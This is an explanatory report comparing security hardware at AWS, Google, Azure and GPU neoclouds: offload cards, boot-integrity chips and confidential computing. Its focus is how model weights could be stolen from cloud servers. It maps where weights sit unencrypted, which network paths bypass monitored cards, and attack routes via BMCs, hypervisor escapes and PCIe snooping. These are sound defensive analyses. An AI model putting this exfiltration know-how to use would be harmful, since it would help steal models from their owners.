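# Security hardware at hyperscale clouds and GPU neoclouds: custom chips compared with commodity servers

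## What a cloud server is made of and who could take a model from it

Cloud companies rent out computers in their own data centres. Customers who train or run AI models rent servers built around graphics processors (GPUs) from two kinds of company, hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies; the three that matter here are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) named CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius as the four neocloud giants, with CoreWeave by far the largest. They expected neoclouds to grow to more than a third of all GPU demand. The two groups also trade with each other, and Microsoft was then spending about $200 million a month on neoclouds'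 GPUs.

The hyperscalers AWS, Google and Microsoft design much of their own hardware, including dedicated security chips and cards. Neoclouds mostly buy OEM servers, which a manufacturer such as Supermicro or Dell designs and sells. A customer who runs a trained model on either kind of cloud hands over its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, collected estimates of $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a copied model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

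### The parts of one server

The DGX B300 is an eight-GPU server from NVIDIA, the company that makes most AI chips. NVIDIA's documentation lists two Intel CPUs and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. These form the host, which runs the operating system and sends data to the GPUs, where nearly all the arithmetic is done. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for a total of 2.3 terabytes. The host connects to the GPUs through PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the devices plugged into a server. The GPUs connect to each other through NVLink, a faster NVIDIA connection.

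Eight network cards connect the GPUs to GPUs in other servers at up to 800 gigabits per second each. Two more cards, NVIDIA BlueField-3s, connect the server to the storage and management networks. The BlueField-3 is a data processing unit (DPU), a card with its own processor that can take networking and storage work off the CPU. Hyperscalers build their own offload cards. Eight self-encrypting drives hold working data, and two smaller drives hold the operating system. The operator (the cloud company and its staff) can encrypt the smaller drives in software.

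When a server is switched on, its CPU first runs boot firmware, a small program stored on the motherboard that finds and starts the operating system. By then, the baseboard management controller (BMC) is already running. The BMC is a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own firmware, operating system and network address (TechSpot, *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*, 2026). Administrators use it to restart a server or reinstall its software, even when the server is off. On the DGX B300, it has its own network port and offers a remote screen, keyboard and disk. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a technician logged in to the BMC gets full access to everything in the machine, and in the wrong hands the effects "can be catastrophic".

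A manufacturer's server looks much the same inside. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes one with the same eight GPUs, eight network cards and two BlueField cards in a different case. In a cluster, such servers are connected to three networks, which Patel and Nishball call front end, back end and out-of-band management. The front end connects servers to the internet and storage, the back end carries traffic between GPUs in different servers, and the management network connects the BMCs, power units and switches.

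### Bare metal and virtual machines

An operator can divide a server among several customers, called tenants, using a hypervisor, which is software that splits one physical machine into virtual machines. Each virtual machine looks like a complete computer to its tenant. The operator can also rent a tenant the whole physical server with no hypervisor in between, an arrangement called bare metal.

GPU customers often want bare metal, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. A customer training a large model uses all eight GPUs in a server, so there is nobody to share it with. Virtualization also takes skill. Patel and Nishball warn that assigning virtual CPU cores to the wrong region of the processor slows traffic between host and GPU, though they add that a competent team can get this right.

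A bare-metal tenant shares the machine with no one, which removes the danger from flaws in the hypervisor. But the tenant has direct access to the hardware, including firmware that will still be there when the next tenant arrives. A tenant who runs software directly on the hardware also does not get Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, because these protect virtual machines. Both are forms of confidential computing, which keeps a tenant's data unreadable to the operator's software while the processor works on it.

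### Where the weights lie unencrypted

A model that isn't in use is stored as a set of files, often in the cloud's network storage. NVIDIA describes loading it as two steps: a program reads the weights from storage into the host's memory, then moves them over PCIe into GPU memory. With cloud storage, the program often downloads the files to the server's own disk first. Loading programs differ in how much of the model they keep in host memory during loading. According to *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025), ordinary code builds each tensor (a block of weights) in host memory before copying it to the GPU, while the fastsafetensors library moves raw groups of weights to the GPU and builds the tensors there. CoreWeave advertises a loader, Tensorizer, that streams from storage and keeps only one tensor at a time in host memory. Engineers built these tools for speed, but the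 tools also reduce how much of the model is in host memory at any moment. With a loader like Tensorizer, the whole model still passes through host memory.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a model's weights stay unchanged in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, in large unbroken regions and a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to reconstruct the model.

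The table traces the weights along this route. Hopper is the NVIDIA GPU generation that includes the H100. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B300.

| Place | Ordinary server | Confidential computing, Hopper | Confidential computing, Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and local disk | Usually encrypted | Usually encrypted | Usually encrypted |
| Network from storage | Usually encrypted | Usually encrypted | Usually encrypted |
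| Host memory | Plaintext | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe, host to GPU | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Plaintext behind access controls | Probably plaintext behind access controls |
| NVLink, GPU to GPU | Plaintext | Plaintext in eight-GPU servers | Encrypted |

The ordinary column describes the usual case. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing causes a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 percent and conclude that most deployed models run without it, though they give no count.

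With confidential computing on, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly. Software in the virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared staging area, the bounce buffer, which anyone on the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a study by outside researchers, recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes during a transfer of 8.25 gibibytes from GPU to host, which is consistent with this design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), also from outside NVIDIA, found that the contents of commands were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was readable in the staging area.

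Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's additions but does not test it, because no cloud then offered the chip in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell restrict access to HBM but do not encrypt its contents, because a GPU reads the weights for every output and encryption would slow each read too much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation. NVIDIA's white paper does not quite settle the question, because it describes the GPU decrypting data on arrival but mentions keys for "GPU memories" in one passage. It is safer to assume that data in Blackwell's memory is unencrypted.

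Customers can also encrypt the weight file and have the loading program decrypt it, as vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* describes. This protects the copy in storage, but the server still needs the key, and the decrypted weights end up in GPU memory.

A model's size also does little to protect it. At full speed, one 800-gigabit network card moves a terabyte in ten seconds, and the BMC's one-gigabit port would need a little over two hours. RAND's assumption that terabyte-sized models are easier to guard, because large copies are easier to notice or block, holds only where somebody watches or limits the traffic.

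### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Every protection in the table's confidential columns rests on the server running the firmware it should be running. Three mechanisms deal with that.

Secure boot blocks startup code that lacks a trusted signature. The boot firmware checks the signature on the next program, the bootloader, against certificates stored on the motherboard, and the machine stops if the signature is missing or wrong. The bootloader then checks the operating system's kernel in the same way, and the kernel checks the drivers. NVIDIA's GPUs similarly load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

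In measured boot, each startup stage computes a fingerprint of the next one and records it in a protected chip before handing over control. Software cannot erase the record until the machine restarts. Measured boot does not block any firmware, so a server with tampered firmware will still start, but the record will contain an unfamiliar fingerprint.

Attestation lets a remote party check that record. The chip signs a statement of the firmware and software the machine is running, and the remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the operator do this before starting the hypervisor, and that the tenant do it again from inside the virtual machine. Without attestation, they write, the host has implicitly trusted its hardware vendors.

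All of this starts from a root of trust, a chip or part of one whose code and keys are hard to alter. Nothing else checks it, and every later check depends on it. In NVIDIA's GPUs, the root of trust is on the processor itself, with an identity key fused in at manufacture.

### Five attackers

The threat to the weights depends on where an attacker stands, and a different part of the server has to hold in each case.

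The attacker may be another tenant, meaning another customer of the same cloud, or an intruder who has taken over a tenant's account. On a shared server, isolation between tenants depends on the hypervisor and the IOMMU, a unit in the CPU that limits which memory a GPU or network card may access. On bare metal, it depends on the network cards and switches that separate customers' traffic, and on the boot firmware and BMC, which must remain unaltered from one rental to the next. Jain and colleagues also consider attacks from a neighbour's GPU on the same NVLink fabric. They cite TunnelS, an attack in which a host with driver-level access, but no part in the victim's work, copied GPU memory during idle moments on the PCIe link without interrupting the service. They are proposing their own defence, so they have some reason to define the threat broadly.

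An outsider on the network has no cloud account and no physical access to the building. Keeping them out depends on the boundary between the internet and the cluster, especially the separation of the management network, since scans keep finding baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that anyone on the internet can reach. Much of what an outsider might try doesn't involve the cloud's hardware. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes using stolen passwords and finding forgotten, less secure copies, and no security chip in a server helps against either.

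The operator's own staff already have access that other attackers must gain. Administrators can log in to the BMC, and on virtualized servers they run the hypervisor, from which they can read a tenant's memory. On an ordinary server, a tenant's protection therefore depends on access controls on the BMC and the hypervisor, which the operator itself sets. The hardware alternative is confidential computing in the CPU and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the BMC's routes to tenant data and let it read only general information about the card's health.

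Someone with physical access to a server is more likely to be a repair technician than a burglar. These servers are built for quick repair. In the DGX B300, the motherboard and GPU trays slide out on rails and the BMC sits on a replaceable module. Drive encryption has to protect the data on a stolen disk, and link encryption has to protect data from an analyser clipped onto the PCIe link. PCIe analysers are common laboratory equipment, and Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes that rebuilt a neural network exactly from recorded PCIe traffic. Only the chip's packaging and access controls protect weights in GPU memory. NVIDIA claims protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as devices inserted on the PCIe or memory bus, and treats "sophisticated" ones as out of scope.

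A supplier, such as the factory, a subcontractor or a warehouse on the shipping route, can tamper with a server before delivery, and so before the operator's other defences apply. The operator then relies on the root of trust, and on attestation to expose firmware that differs from the expected version. Neither helps if the tampering reaches the root of trust itself or adds a component that no check covers. An operator with OEM servers also depends on several companies, since the CPU maker and the motherboard maker each vouch for their own parts.

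### RAND's security levels

The five attackers above differ by position, while RAND ranks attackers by their resources, on a scale now commonly used for protecting weights. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 most professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 is meant for criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 for the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 for the top priorities of the most capable states. Each level adds to the measures of the one below. SL2 requires encryption of weights in transit but does not address insiders. SL4 adds confidential computing and, at critical points, no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware, so the choice between custom and commodity servers starts to matter at this level. RAND drew on 32 interviews to compile the levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but split over SL4 and SL5,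 so the upper half of the scale rests more on informed judgement than on measurement. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues, who are drafting a standard for an industry task force, want it within reach by 2028 or 2029. They count current GPUs among the gaps, because Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's confidential computing to isolate their memory and verify their code.

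## Company documents: offload cards at AWS, Google and Azure

On a server without an offload card, the software that manages the machine runs on the same CPU as the customers' work. Most of a virtual machine's instructions run directly on the processor. When it executes a privileged instruction, such as one that changes a CPU control register, the processor switches to the hypervisor, which works out a permitted result and resumes the virtual machine. This takes fairly little code. But virtual machines also need network cards and disks, and a server doesn't have enough for each to have its own. Programs called device models imitate a private network card and disk for each virtual machine and pass its data to the shared hardware.

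Device models need drivers, and drivers need a full operating system underneath them. AWS explains in its *Traditional virtualization primer* that hypervisors commonly run this operating system in a privileged virtual machine. This virtual machine is called dom0 in Xen, the open-source hypervisor that AWS used on its early servers, and the root partition in Microsoft's Hyper-V. AWS's dom0 ran a version of Amazon Linux. According to the trade site ServeTheHome, the CPU that AWS was renting out also had to handle networking, storage and management.

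Dom0 can typically read the memory of every virtual machine on the server, including any model weights held there. It is also an ordinary Linux system with drivers, a network connection and usually some way for an administrator to log in. A tenant who exploits a bug in a device model may gain access to Dom0.

An offload card takes over device models and management software. AWS, Google and Microsoft all now use such cards, to different degrees. Almost all public information about their cards comes from the companies themselves and describes how the systems are meant to behave.

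### The cards in AWS Nitro

AWS moved away from dom0 in stages over several years. Amazon's chief technology officer wrote in the blog post *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) that the company had optimized the old design to its limit and needed a different architecture to further improve performance and security. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, the C5 server type of 2017 was the first to run entirely without dom0. Every server type AWS has launched since the start of 2018 uses the Nitro System, which AWS describes in its white paper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (2024).

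The Nitro Cards now do the work that dom0 used to do. They are small computers with processors and firmware that AWS designs. AWS lists separate cards for the customer's private network (VPC, or virtual private cloud), for remote disks (Elastic Block Store, or EBS) and for disks inside the server. Another card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others. According to the white paper's chapter *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards plug into the main board over PCIe and share its case and power supply, but they run their own code on their own processors. A private network inside the server links the cards to each other and to the BMC, if the server has one. AWS keeps that network separate from the main board, where tenants' code runs.

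The Nitro Controller is the server's only gateway to the control plane, the AWS services that create, change and delete customers' machines. AWS authenticates and logs every command and lets each service issue only the commands it needs. AWS also says it has mathematically proved that the code that reads these commands has no memory-safety errors, which can let a malformed message read or overwrite a program's memory. The proof covers only the reading of messages, so it would not stop a valid command sent with an AWS service's stolen credentials. The narrow permissions are meant to limit the damage in that case.

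The storage cards also encrypt both remote and local disks. The last three versions of the network card encrypt all traffic between a customer's servers if the machines at both ends have compatible cards. According to AWS, the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected volatile memory, where neither AWS operators nor code on the main CPU can access them.

### What still runs on the CPU

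When AWS divides a server into virtual machines, it still needs a hypervisor on the main CPU. The Nitro Hypervisor is a heavily stripped-down version of KVM, the hypervisor in Linux. It takes start and stop commands from the Controller, divides up memory and processor cores, and assigns devices, including GPUs, to virtual machines. It has no networking code, general-purpose file system, peripheral drivers, shell or other interactive login. The Controller keeps a signed copy of the hypervisor on its own encrypted drive and supplies it to the main board through a read-only boot disk.

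SR-IOV, a PCIe feature, lets one card appear as many smaller ones, called virtual functions. The hypervisor assigns virtual functions to a virtual machine. Data then moves directly between that machine's memory and the card and no longer passes through a device model.

The general-purpose operating system is gone, along with its drivers and logins, but some code outside the virtual machine can still reach a tenant's memory. The hypervisor can, because it sets the boundaries between virtual machines. The cards read and write tenant memory in normal operation, within limits that the IOMMU should enforce. The Controller supplies the hypervisor, so anyone who could replace the Controller's software could presumably replace the hypervisor too. AWS (2026) says in its own slides that it has since added the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a formal proof that virtual machines stay isolated from each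 other.

In bare-metal mode, Nitro cards still provide the network and disks, so AWS keeps control of encryption and network access even though the tenant controls the whole main board. On a bare-metal server with ordinary network cards and drives, the operator has to enforce these elsewhere, usually in switches and storage servers. A separate Nitro Security Chip stops the CPU from rewriting the server's firmware.

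### What a tenant who breaks out finds

In the older design, a tenant who used a hypervisor bug to escape from a virtual machine would probably be close to dom0, with a shell, standard tools and a network connection into the operator's internal systems. On Nitro, the attacker could run privileged code on the CPU but would have very little to work with, in what AWS calls an "inhospitable environment". The hypervisor has no access to the AWS network because the cards handle every outside connection. An attacker would have to bring their own tools and then break into a card across PCIe.

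AWS's argument here is mostly about how hard it would be for an attacker to reach other machines. It gives less assurance to other tenants on the same server. Code running with the hypervisor's privileges should be able to read their memory, including any model weights on their way to a GPU, unless those tenants use confidential computing. This risk doesn't arise when a server has a single tenant, as large GPU servers often do.

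In *Passive communications design*, AWS sets out a rule that limits what an escaped tenant could do next: Nitro System components never initiate outbound communication. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private channel and replies to them. The Controller does the same with the control plane, even for tasks that would normally involve sending data out, such as reporting usage metrics and logs, which the control plane requests at regular intervals.

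This makes some attacks much easier to notice. On most systems, a defender has to pick out malicious outgoing connections from many legitimate ones. On Nitro, any attempt by the hypervisor or the Controller to open a connection means there is either a firmware bug or an intruder. AWS says it has designed the service to contain the problem and alert its staff.

The rule doesn't apply to tenants' own traffic, because tenants need to start connections. An attacker who had read a neighbour's memory could copy the data into their own virtual machine and send it out from there as normal traffic, without the hypervisor or the Controller starting a connection. So passive communication protects AWS's internal network better than it protects a neighbour's weights, at least against an attacker who already controls the hypervisor.

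### Worked example: attaching an encrypted disk

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes a customer attaching an encrypted EBS volume (a disk that the server reaches over the network) to a running machine. The volume could hold a model's weights, for example.

1. The customer sends the attach command, and AWS checks who they are and whether they may use it.
2. The control plane reserves a device on the server's EBS card. For a virtual machine this is a virtual function; for a bare-metal server it is a physical function, meaning the full PCIe device.
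3. The control plane gives the Controller the details of the storage servers. It also retrieves the volume's data key, which AWS stores in encrypted form alongside the volume. Only AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds the key that can decrypt it.
4. KMS checks that the customer may use that key and has recently authorized its use, then decrypts the data key.
5. KMS encrypts the data key again, this time with the public key of the one physical server that will use the volume, and sends it over an encrypted connection.
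6. The Nitro Card in that server decrypts the data key and keeps it in volatile memory for as long as the volume stays attached.
7. The Controller tells the hypervisor to assign the new disk to the virtual machine, which sees it as an ordinary drive. On bare metal, the card notifies the CPU directly.

From then on, the card encrypts each block before it leaves the server and decrypts it when it comes back. Someone who taps the network or steals a drive from a storage server gets only encrypted data. Copying the encrypted data key doesn't help them, because only one card has the private key that can decrypt it.

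However, the protection stops at the card, which sends decrypted data across PCIe to the host's memory. On a server without confidential computing, the weights are readable there. AWS notes that customers can add their own encrypting file system, which keeps the data unreadable until it reaches the customer's operating system. The design also depends on the customer's credentials staying secure. Someone who steals an identity with permission to attach volumes and use the key can attach the weights to a machine they control, and every step above will work normally for them.

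In step 5, the EBS control plane sends KMS the destination server's public key, but AWS doesn't describe how KMS would detect a public key that belonged to another machine. There may well be a check, and it matters a lot for insider attacks, because anyone who could substitute a different public key could redirect the data key.

### Google's Titanium

Google uses the name Titanium for a family of parts. *Titanium* lists Titan security chips, a Google-designed local SSD, an offload card (the Titanium adapter) and Titanium offload processors (TOPs). Google places TOPs throughout its data centres, so some of the work runs outside the server. The adapter runs networking and storage in separate domains, which lets Google update one without disturbing the other or the tenant's work.

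Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes offload processors that encrypt data both in storage and on the network. Google's network cards use PSP, a standard for encrypting traffic in hardware, and Google says it encrypts customer data whenever the data crosses its switches. Machines with storage drives never keep the drives' keys permanently. Google can require proof that a storage server has the right hardware identity and unaltered firmware before a key service releases a key to it.

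Google gives no step-by-step account like AWS's disk example, so it is harder to tell where a key sits in readable form while a server is using it. Google sells an optional confidential mode for its Hyperdisk Balanced storage, in which only a hardware-protected enclave handles the sensitive keys. That suggests the standard product gives a weaker guarantee, though Google doesn't describe the difference in detail.

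Google also lists the threats it has considered, including a tenant who escapes from a virtual machine and reaches other tenants' data on the same server. It counters this threat with confidential computing and with Titan chips that stop the attacker from leaving anything behind in the firmware. It doesn't use the offload card for this. A customer without confidential computing therefore has to rely on the hypervisor having no exploitable bugs. The same is true on Nitro, but Google is more direct about it.

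The document also covers Google's X4 servers, which a third party designed. On these servers, the offload processors sit in front of the management traffic. Google says this frees it from relying on the third party's authentication or network security. The arrangement is a useful precedent for neoclouds because it puts custom hardware around a bought server without redesigning the server.

Google also offers bare-metal servers. Between customers, it fully power-cycles each machine and checks its firmware against the expected fingerprints.

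### Azure Boost

Microsoft announced its version later. In *Introducing Microsoft Azure Boost Preview*, Uritsky (2023) described a system that moves networking, storage and host management from the server onto purpose-built hardware. Four months later, *Announcing the general availability of Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2023) described the card's main parts. A small Linux computer on a chip handles management, and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits Microsoft can reconfigure in software, moves the network and storage data. A separate chip, Cerberus, is the card's root of trust.

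Microsoft's card runs Linux, a notable difference from the Nitro Hypervisor, though the Nitro Cards' firmware would be a fairer comparison. AWS discloses less about that firmware. Microsoft says that its card runs only code the company has signed and gives each program only the privileges it needs, and that most new code is written in Rust, a memory-safe language. An attacker who reached the card could still try to exploit its general-purpose kernel.

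Microsoft is less clear about what remains on the main CPU. In *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*, it says that management services run on the Boost controller and customers' workloads run on the CPU, with a hardware separation between the two. It doesn't say whether it has removed the root partition, as AWS says it did with dom0, or only made it smaller. Any privileged operating system left on the CPU could still read tenant memory.

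Microsoft says less than AWS or Google about encryption on the card. Uritsky wrote that Azure Boost SSDs encrypt each customer's local data with a distinct key and securely purge the data when the virtual machine ends, but in November 2023 only some virtual machine sizes in preview had these drives. Microsoft doesn't say in its Azure Boost documentation whether the card encrypts network traffic. Many of Azure's keys may sit in a different chip, the Integrated HSM (hardware security module), which uses a key without releasing it to the workload. In the Hot Chips talk *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, Kelly (2025) said Microsoft was putting one in every new Azure server that year. If a customer encrypts a weight file, this kind of chip can protect the key.

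Blocks and Files' *Microsoft bolsters Azure infra with Fungible-derived DPU* covers a later chip, the Azure Boost DPU, which came out of Microsoft's purchase of the startup Fungible.

| | AWS Nitro | Google Titanium | Azure Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the card | Networking, remote and local storage, all server management | Networking and storage; also screens management traffic on some third-party machines | Networking, storage, host management |
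| Left on the main CPU | A minimal hypervisor, or nothing on bare metal | A hypervisor for virtual machines | A hypervisor; Microsoft doesn't specify how much of the host operating system remains |
| Network encryption | Network card, if both ends have compatible cards | Offload processors and network cards, using PSP | No mention in the Boost documentation |
| Storage encryption | Storage cards, for remote and local disks | Offload processors, plus self-encrypting drives | Boost SSDs, for local disks on servers that have them |
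| Where keys sit | The card's volatile memory | Never permanently on the machine with the drives; location during use unclear | One key per customer on Boost SSDs, location unclear; Integrated HSM for other keys |
| Bare metal | Yes | Yes | No mention in the Boost documentation |
| Main gaps | How KMS verifies the destination server's key | Path of a storage key from start to finish | Remaining privileged software; network encryption |

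### How far the cards cover GPU servers

All three companies put their cards in GPU servers, but their documents describe this in much less detail. AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) announced servers based on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that work as one machine, and described them as "powered by the AWS Nitro System". AWS says the same of its UltraServers in general, including those with its own Trainium chips, and says that its P6-B300 servers, which use the newer B300 GPU, also run on Nitro. However, the white paper came out more than a year before the GB200 servers and describes main boards with Intel, AMD or AWS's own Graviton processors, while the GB200 uses NVIDIA's Grace CPU in the same module as the GPUs. AWS probably carried the design over to the GB200 servers, but the public description doesn't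 cover them specifically.

Google's general Titanium page leaves its main GPU servers out of the list of machines that Titanium supports, but Google Cloud's *GPU network bandwidth* lists two Titanium network cards in each of the rack-scale servers, A4X (GB200) and A4X Max (GB300). The cards carry storage, management and internet traffic.

Microsoft's documents conflict on which GPU servers have Azure Boost. The Azure Boost documentation lists only one GPU series, NVadsv5, and none of the large AI servers. But Microsoft wrote that every GB200 server would have the latest Azure Boost, and Waqar (2025), in *Reimagining AI at scale*, said that the GB300 servers have both Azure Boost and the Integrated HSM. Waqar runs Azure's hardware engineering, so the list is most likely out of date.

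Azure's GB300 virtual machines also give a rough idea of how much work the card hasn't taken over from the host. Microsoft's *ND GB300 v6 series* lists 128 virtual CPUs per machine, from two Grace processors. Google's bare-metal A4X Max offers 144 from the same pair, so Microsoft keeps back 16, possibly for the hypervisor and host software. The Azure machines also don't support live migration or memory-preserving updates, which let a cloud patch a host without restarting customers' work. Fixing a flaw in the host software may therefore mean interrupting the customer, although Microsoft can still update the Boost card separately.

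### The traffic that goes around the card

GPUs in different servers exchange data constantly during training, and often while running large models. To speed this up, clouds use GPUDirect RDMA, an NVIDIA technology that lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU or the host's memory. This access makes the network card very sensitive for anyone protecting model weights, because it can reach the memory where the weights are stored unencrypted.

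AWS uses its own network device, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), for traffic between GPUs. A full GB200 rack has up to 28.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 400 gigabits per second per GPU, and AWS confirms that EFA uses GPUDirect RDMA. In its design paper, AWS says the Nitro Cards encrypt all VPC traffic between compatible machines but doesn't mention EFA by name, so it is unclear from the paper whether this includes traffic between GPUs.

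Google and Microsoft use NVIDIA's network cards, and most of the bandwidth runs through them:

| Server | Rented as | Between GPU servers | General network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google A4X (GB200) | Virtual machine | 1,600 Gb/s, NVIDIA ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s, Titanium |
| Google A4X Max (GB300) | Bare metal | 3,200 Gb/s, NVIDIA ConnectX-8 | 400 Gb/s, Titanium |
| Azure ND GB300 v6 | Virtual machine | 3,200 Gb/s, InfiniBand | 160 Gb/s, Ethernet |

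On these machines, 80 to 95 percent of the network capacity bypasses the company's general-purpose cards. This can be hard to see from the branding. Google Cloud advertises a "Titanium ML network adapter" for its A4 and A4X servers, but says it builds on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7. Google may have added its own firmware or controls, but it doesn't specify them.

Neither Google nor Microsoft makes clear whether it encrypts traffic on its GPU networks. Google says that some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", which could refer to its GPU networks, its TPU clusters, or both. Microsoft gives the speeds of its InfiniBand and NVLink connections but doesn't mention encryption.

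Under Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, the ConnectX cards on the GPU network can't have external addresses or connect to other private networks, so they have no route to the internet. Weights leaving by network would have to go through the Titanium cards. Sending a terabyte takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and would take 50 seconds on Azure's 160-gigabit connection. The offload card would be a natural place to cap or log outgoing traffic, but none of the three companies describes using its card that way to protect weights.

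Traffic is less tightly controlled inside the GPU network, where Google allows all of it by default. Customers with virtual machines can add a limited set of firewall rules, but customers with bare-metal servers can't add any. Bare-metal customers also get the ConnectX cards' physical functions, while virtual machines get only virtual functions. Because this gives bare-metal customers control of so much of the card, their separation from other customers has to depend on the switches or on firmware they can't change, and Google doesn't specify which. On A4X Max the local SSDs also attach to the ConnectX cards, so even weights cached on the server's own disks may never pass through a Titanium card. Google's next generation of servers, A5X, is also bare metal. It combines NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks with ConnectX-9 cards, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand AI Hypercomputer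 Platform at Next 2026* (2026).

Microsoft is also moving towards standard parts. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes its Fairwater data centres, which connect hundreds of thousands of GB200 and GB300 GPUs over an Ethernet network separate from the general one. Microsoft writes its own operating system for the switches, SONiC, but says it chose this approach partly to use commodity hardware and avoid depending on one vendor. In this part of the data centre, a hyperscaler and a neocloud may be buying quite similar equipment.

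Within a rack, GPUs communicate over NVLink. At all three companies, this traffic doesn't pass through an offload card, so the GPUs themselves have to do any encryption. At Google, the 18 servers in a rack share one NVLink network of 72 GPUs, and Google tells customers who need only one rack that they can leave out the ConnectX network.

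## Company documents: chips that check firmware at boot

Offload cards take work off a server's main CPU, but the first code that CPU runs still comes from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. An attacker who can rewrite that chip controls the machine before the hypervisor or any security software loads. The change also remains after the operating system is reinstalled. Secure boot can't detect it by itself if the checking starts in the boot firmware.

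AWS, Google and Microsoft have each added a small chip that starts before the CPU or verifies the firmware the CPU runs. Google has published the most detail about its chip, Titan.

### How Titan starts a server

Google designed the first Titan in 2014. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a low-power microcontroller with its own processor, memory and random number generator. It sits between the boot flash and the processor that reads the flash, on a slow serial connection called the SPI bus. That processor may be a CPU, a BMC or an AI accelerator. Because Titan can read every byte of the boot firmware first, a server starts like this:

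1. Titan holds the CPU in reset, a state in which it runs nothing. Meanwhile Titan runs its own boot ROM, code that the factory built into the chip and nobody can change.
2. Titan tests its own memory, including the ROM, for tampering.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes the firmware's identity into the chip's keys, so different firmware would get different keys.
4. The boot ROM loads that firmware.
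5. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. The CPU can't read the flash until the check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the CPU from reset.
7. The boot firmware loads the next programs, and the CPU can send their fingerprints to Titan.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, because it can identify the code on the machine from the first instruction on. It can also tell which microcode patches (small corrections to the CPU's internal code) the CPU fetched before that instruction.

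Titan checks signatures again whenever someone updates the boot firmware, and only authentic images reach the flash. This blocks hidden backdoors and bad updates that would leave the machine unable to start. Google can also revoke old versions, so Titan rejects them if an attacker tries to install one that has a known flaw but a valid signature.

If someone swaps the flash chip itself, Titan reports the unexpected contents to Google's control plane, which should then block the machine. Google Cloud says its custom motherboards can also repair themselves. One Titan holds backup firmware for critical devices and connects to the board's other roots of trust over separate signal lines. This lets Google restore a machine whose network and PCIe connections no longer work, and its latest designs can rebuild the whole machine from one working Titan.

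These checks happen only when the server starts or its firmware changes, so they don't stop an intruder from using a hypervisor bug to read weights from a running server's memory.

### Giving each chip an identity

Google also puts new Titan chips through a factory process so it can tell them from counterfeits. The process runs with no people present, in a closed room at the contractor that packages and tests the chips. A machine connects each new chip to a Scribe, another Titan chip that Google has covered in epoxy with tamper-evident markings.

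The Scribe loads a setup program into the new chip, which checks the program against a public key in its ROM. The program then generates a random secret inside the chip and burns it into fuses, which are links that can change only once. The chip derives a key pair from this secret and sends the Scribe only the public key, which the Scribe signs and uploads to a Google registry. When a server later joins Google's network, Google's systems look up its Titan chip in that registry.

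Stealing a Scribe wouldn't help an attacker much, because it holds its signing key only in volatile memory. The key is lost when the power goes off, and the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy from Google each time it starts. The chip-design company Cadence, reporting on a Google talk, says each Titan moves through six life-cycle stages by blowing fuses and can't return to an earlier one. None of its features work in the first stage, which deters theft of unfinished chips.

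The identity also helps detect tampering by insiders. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) explains that Titan can sign audit logs together with a counter that only goes up. Someone with full control of the machine could still delete an entry, but the missing counter value would reveal the deletion.

### Credentials that depend on a clean boot

Google's machines authenticate to each other before they exchange traffic. Each has a credential made up of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal authority. According to Google Cloud, Titan seals the credential by encrypting it under a rule about which software the machine must have booted.

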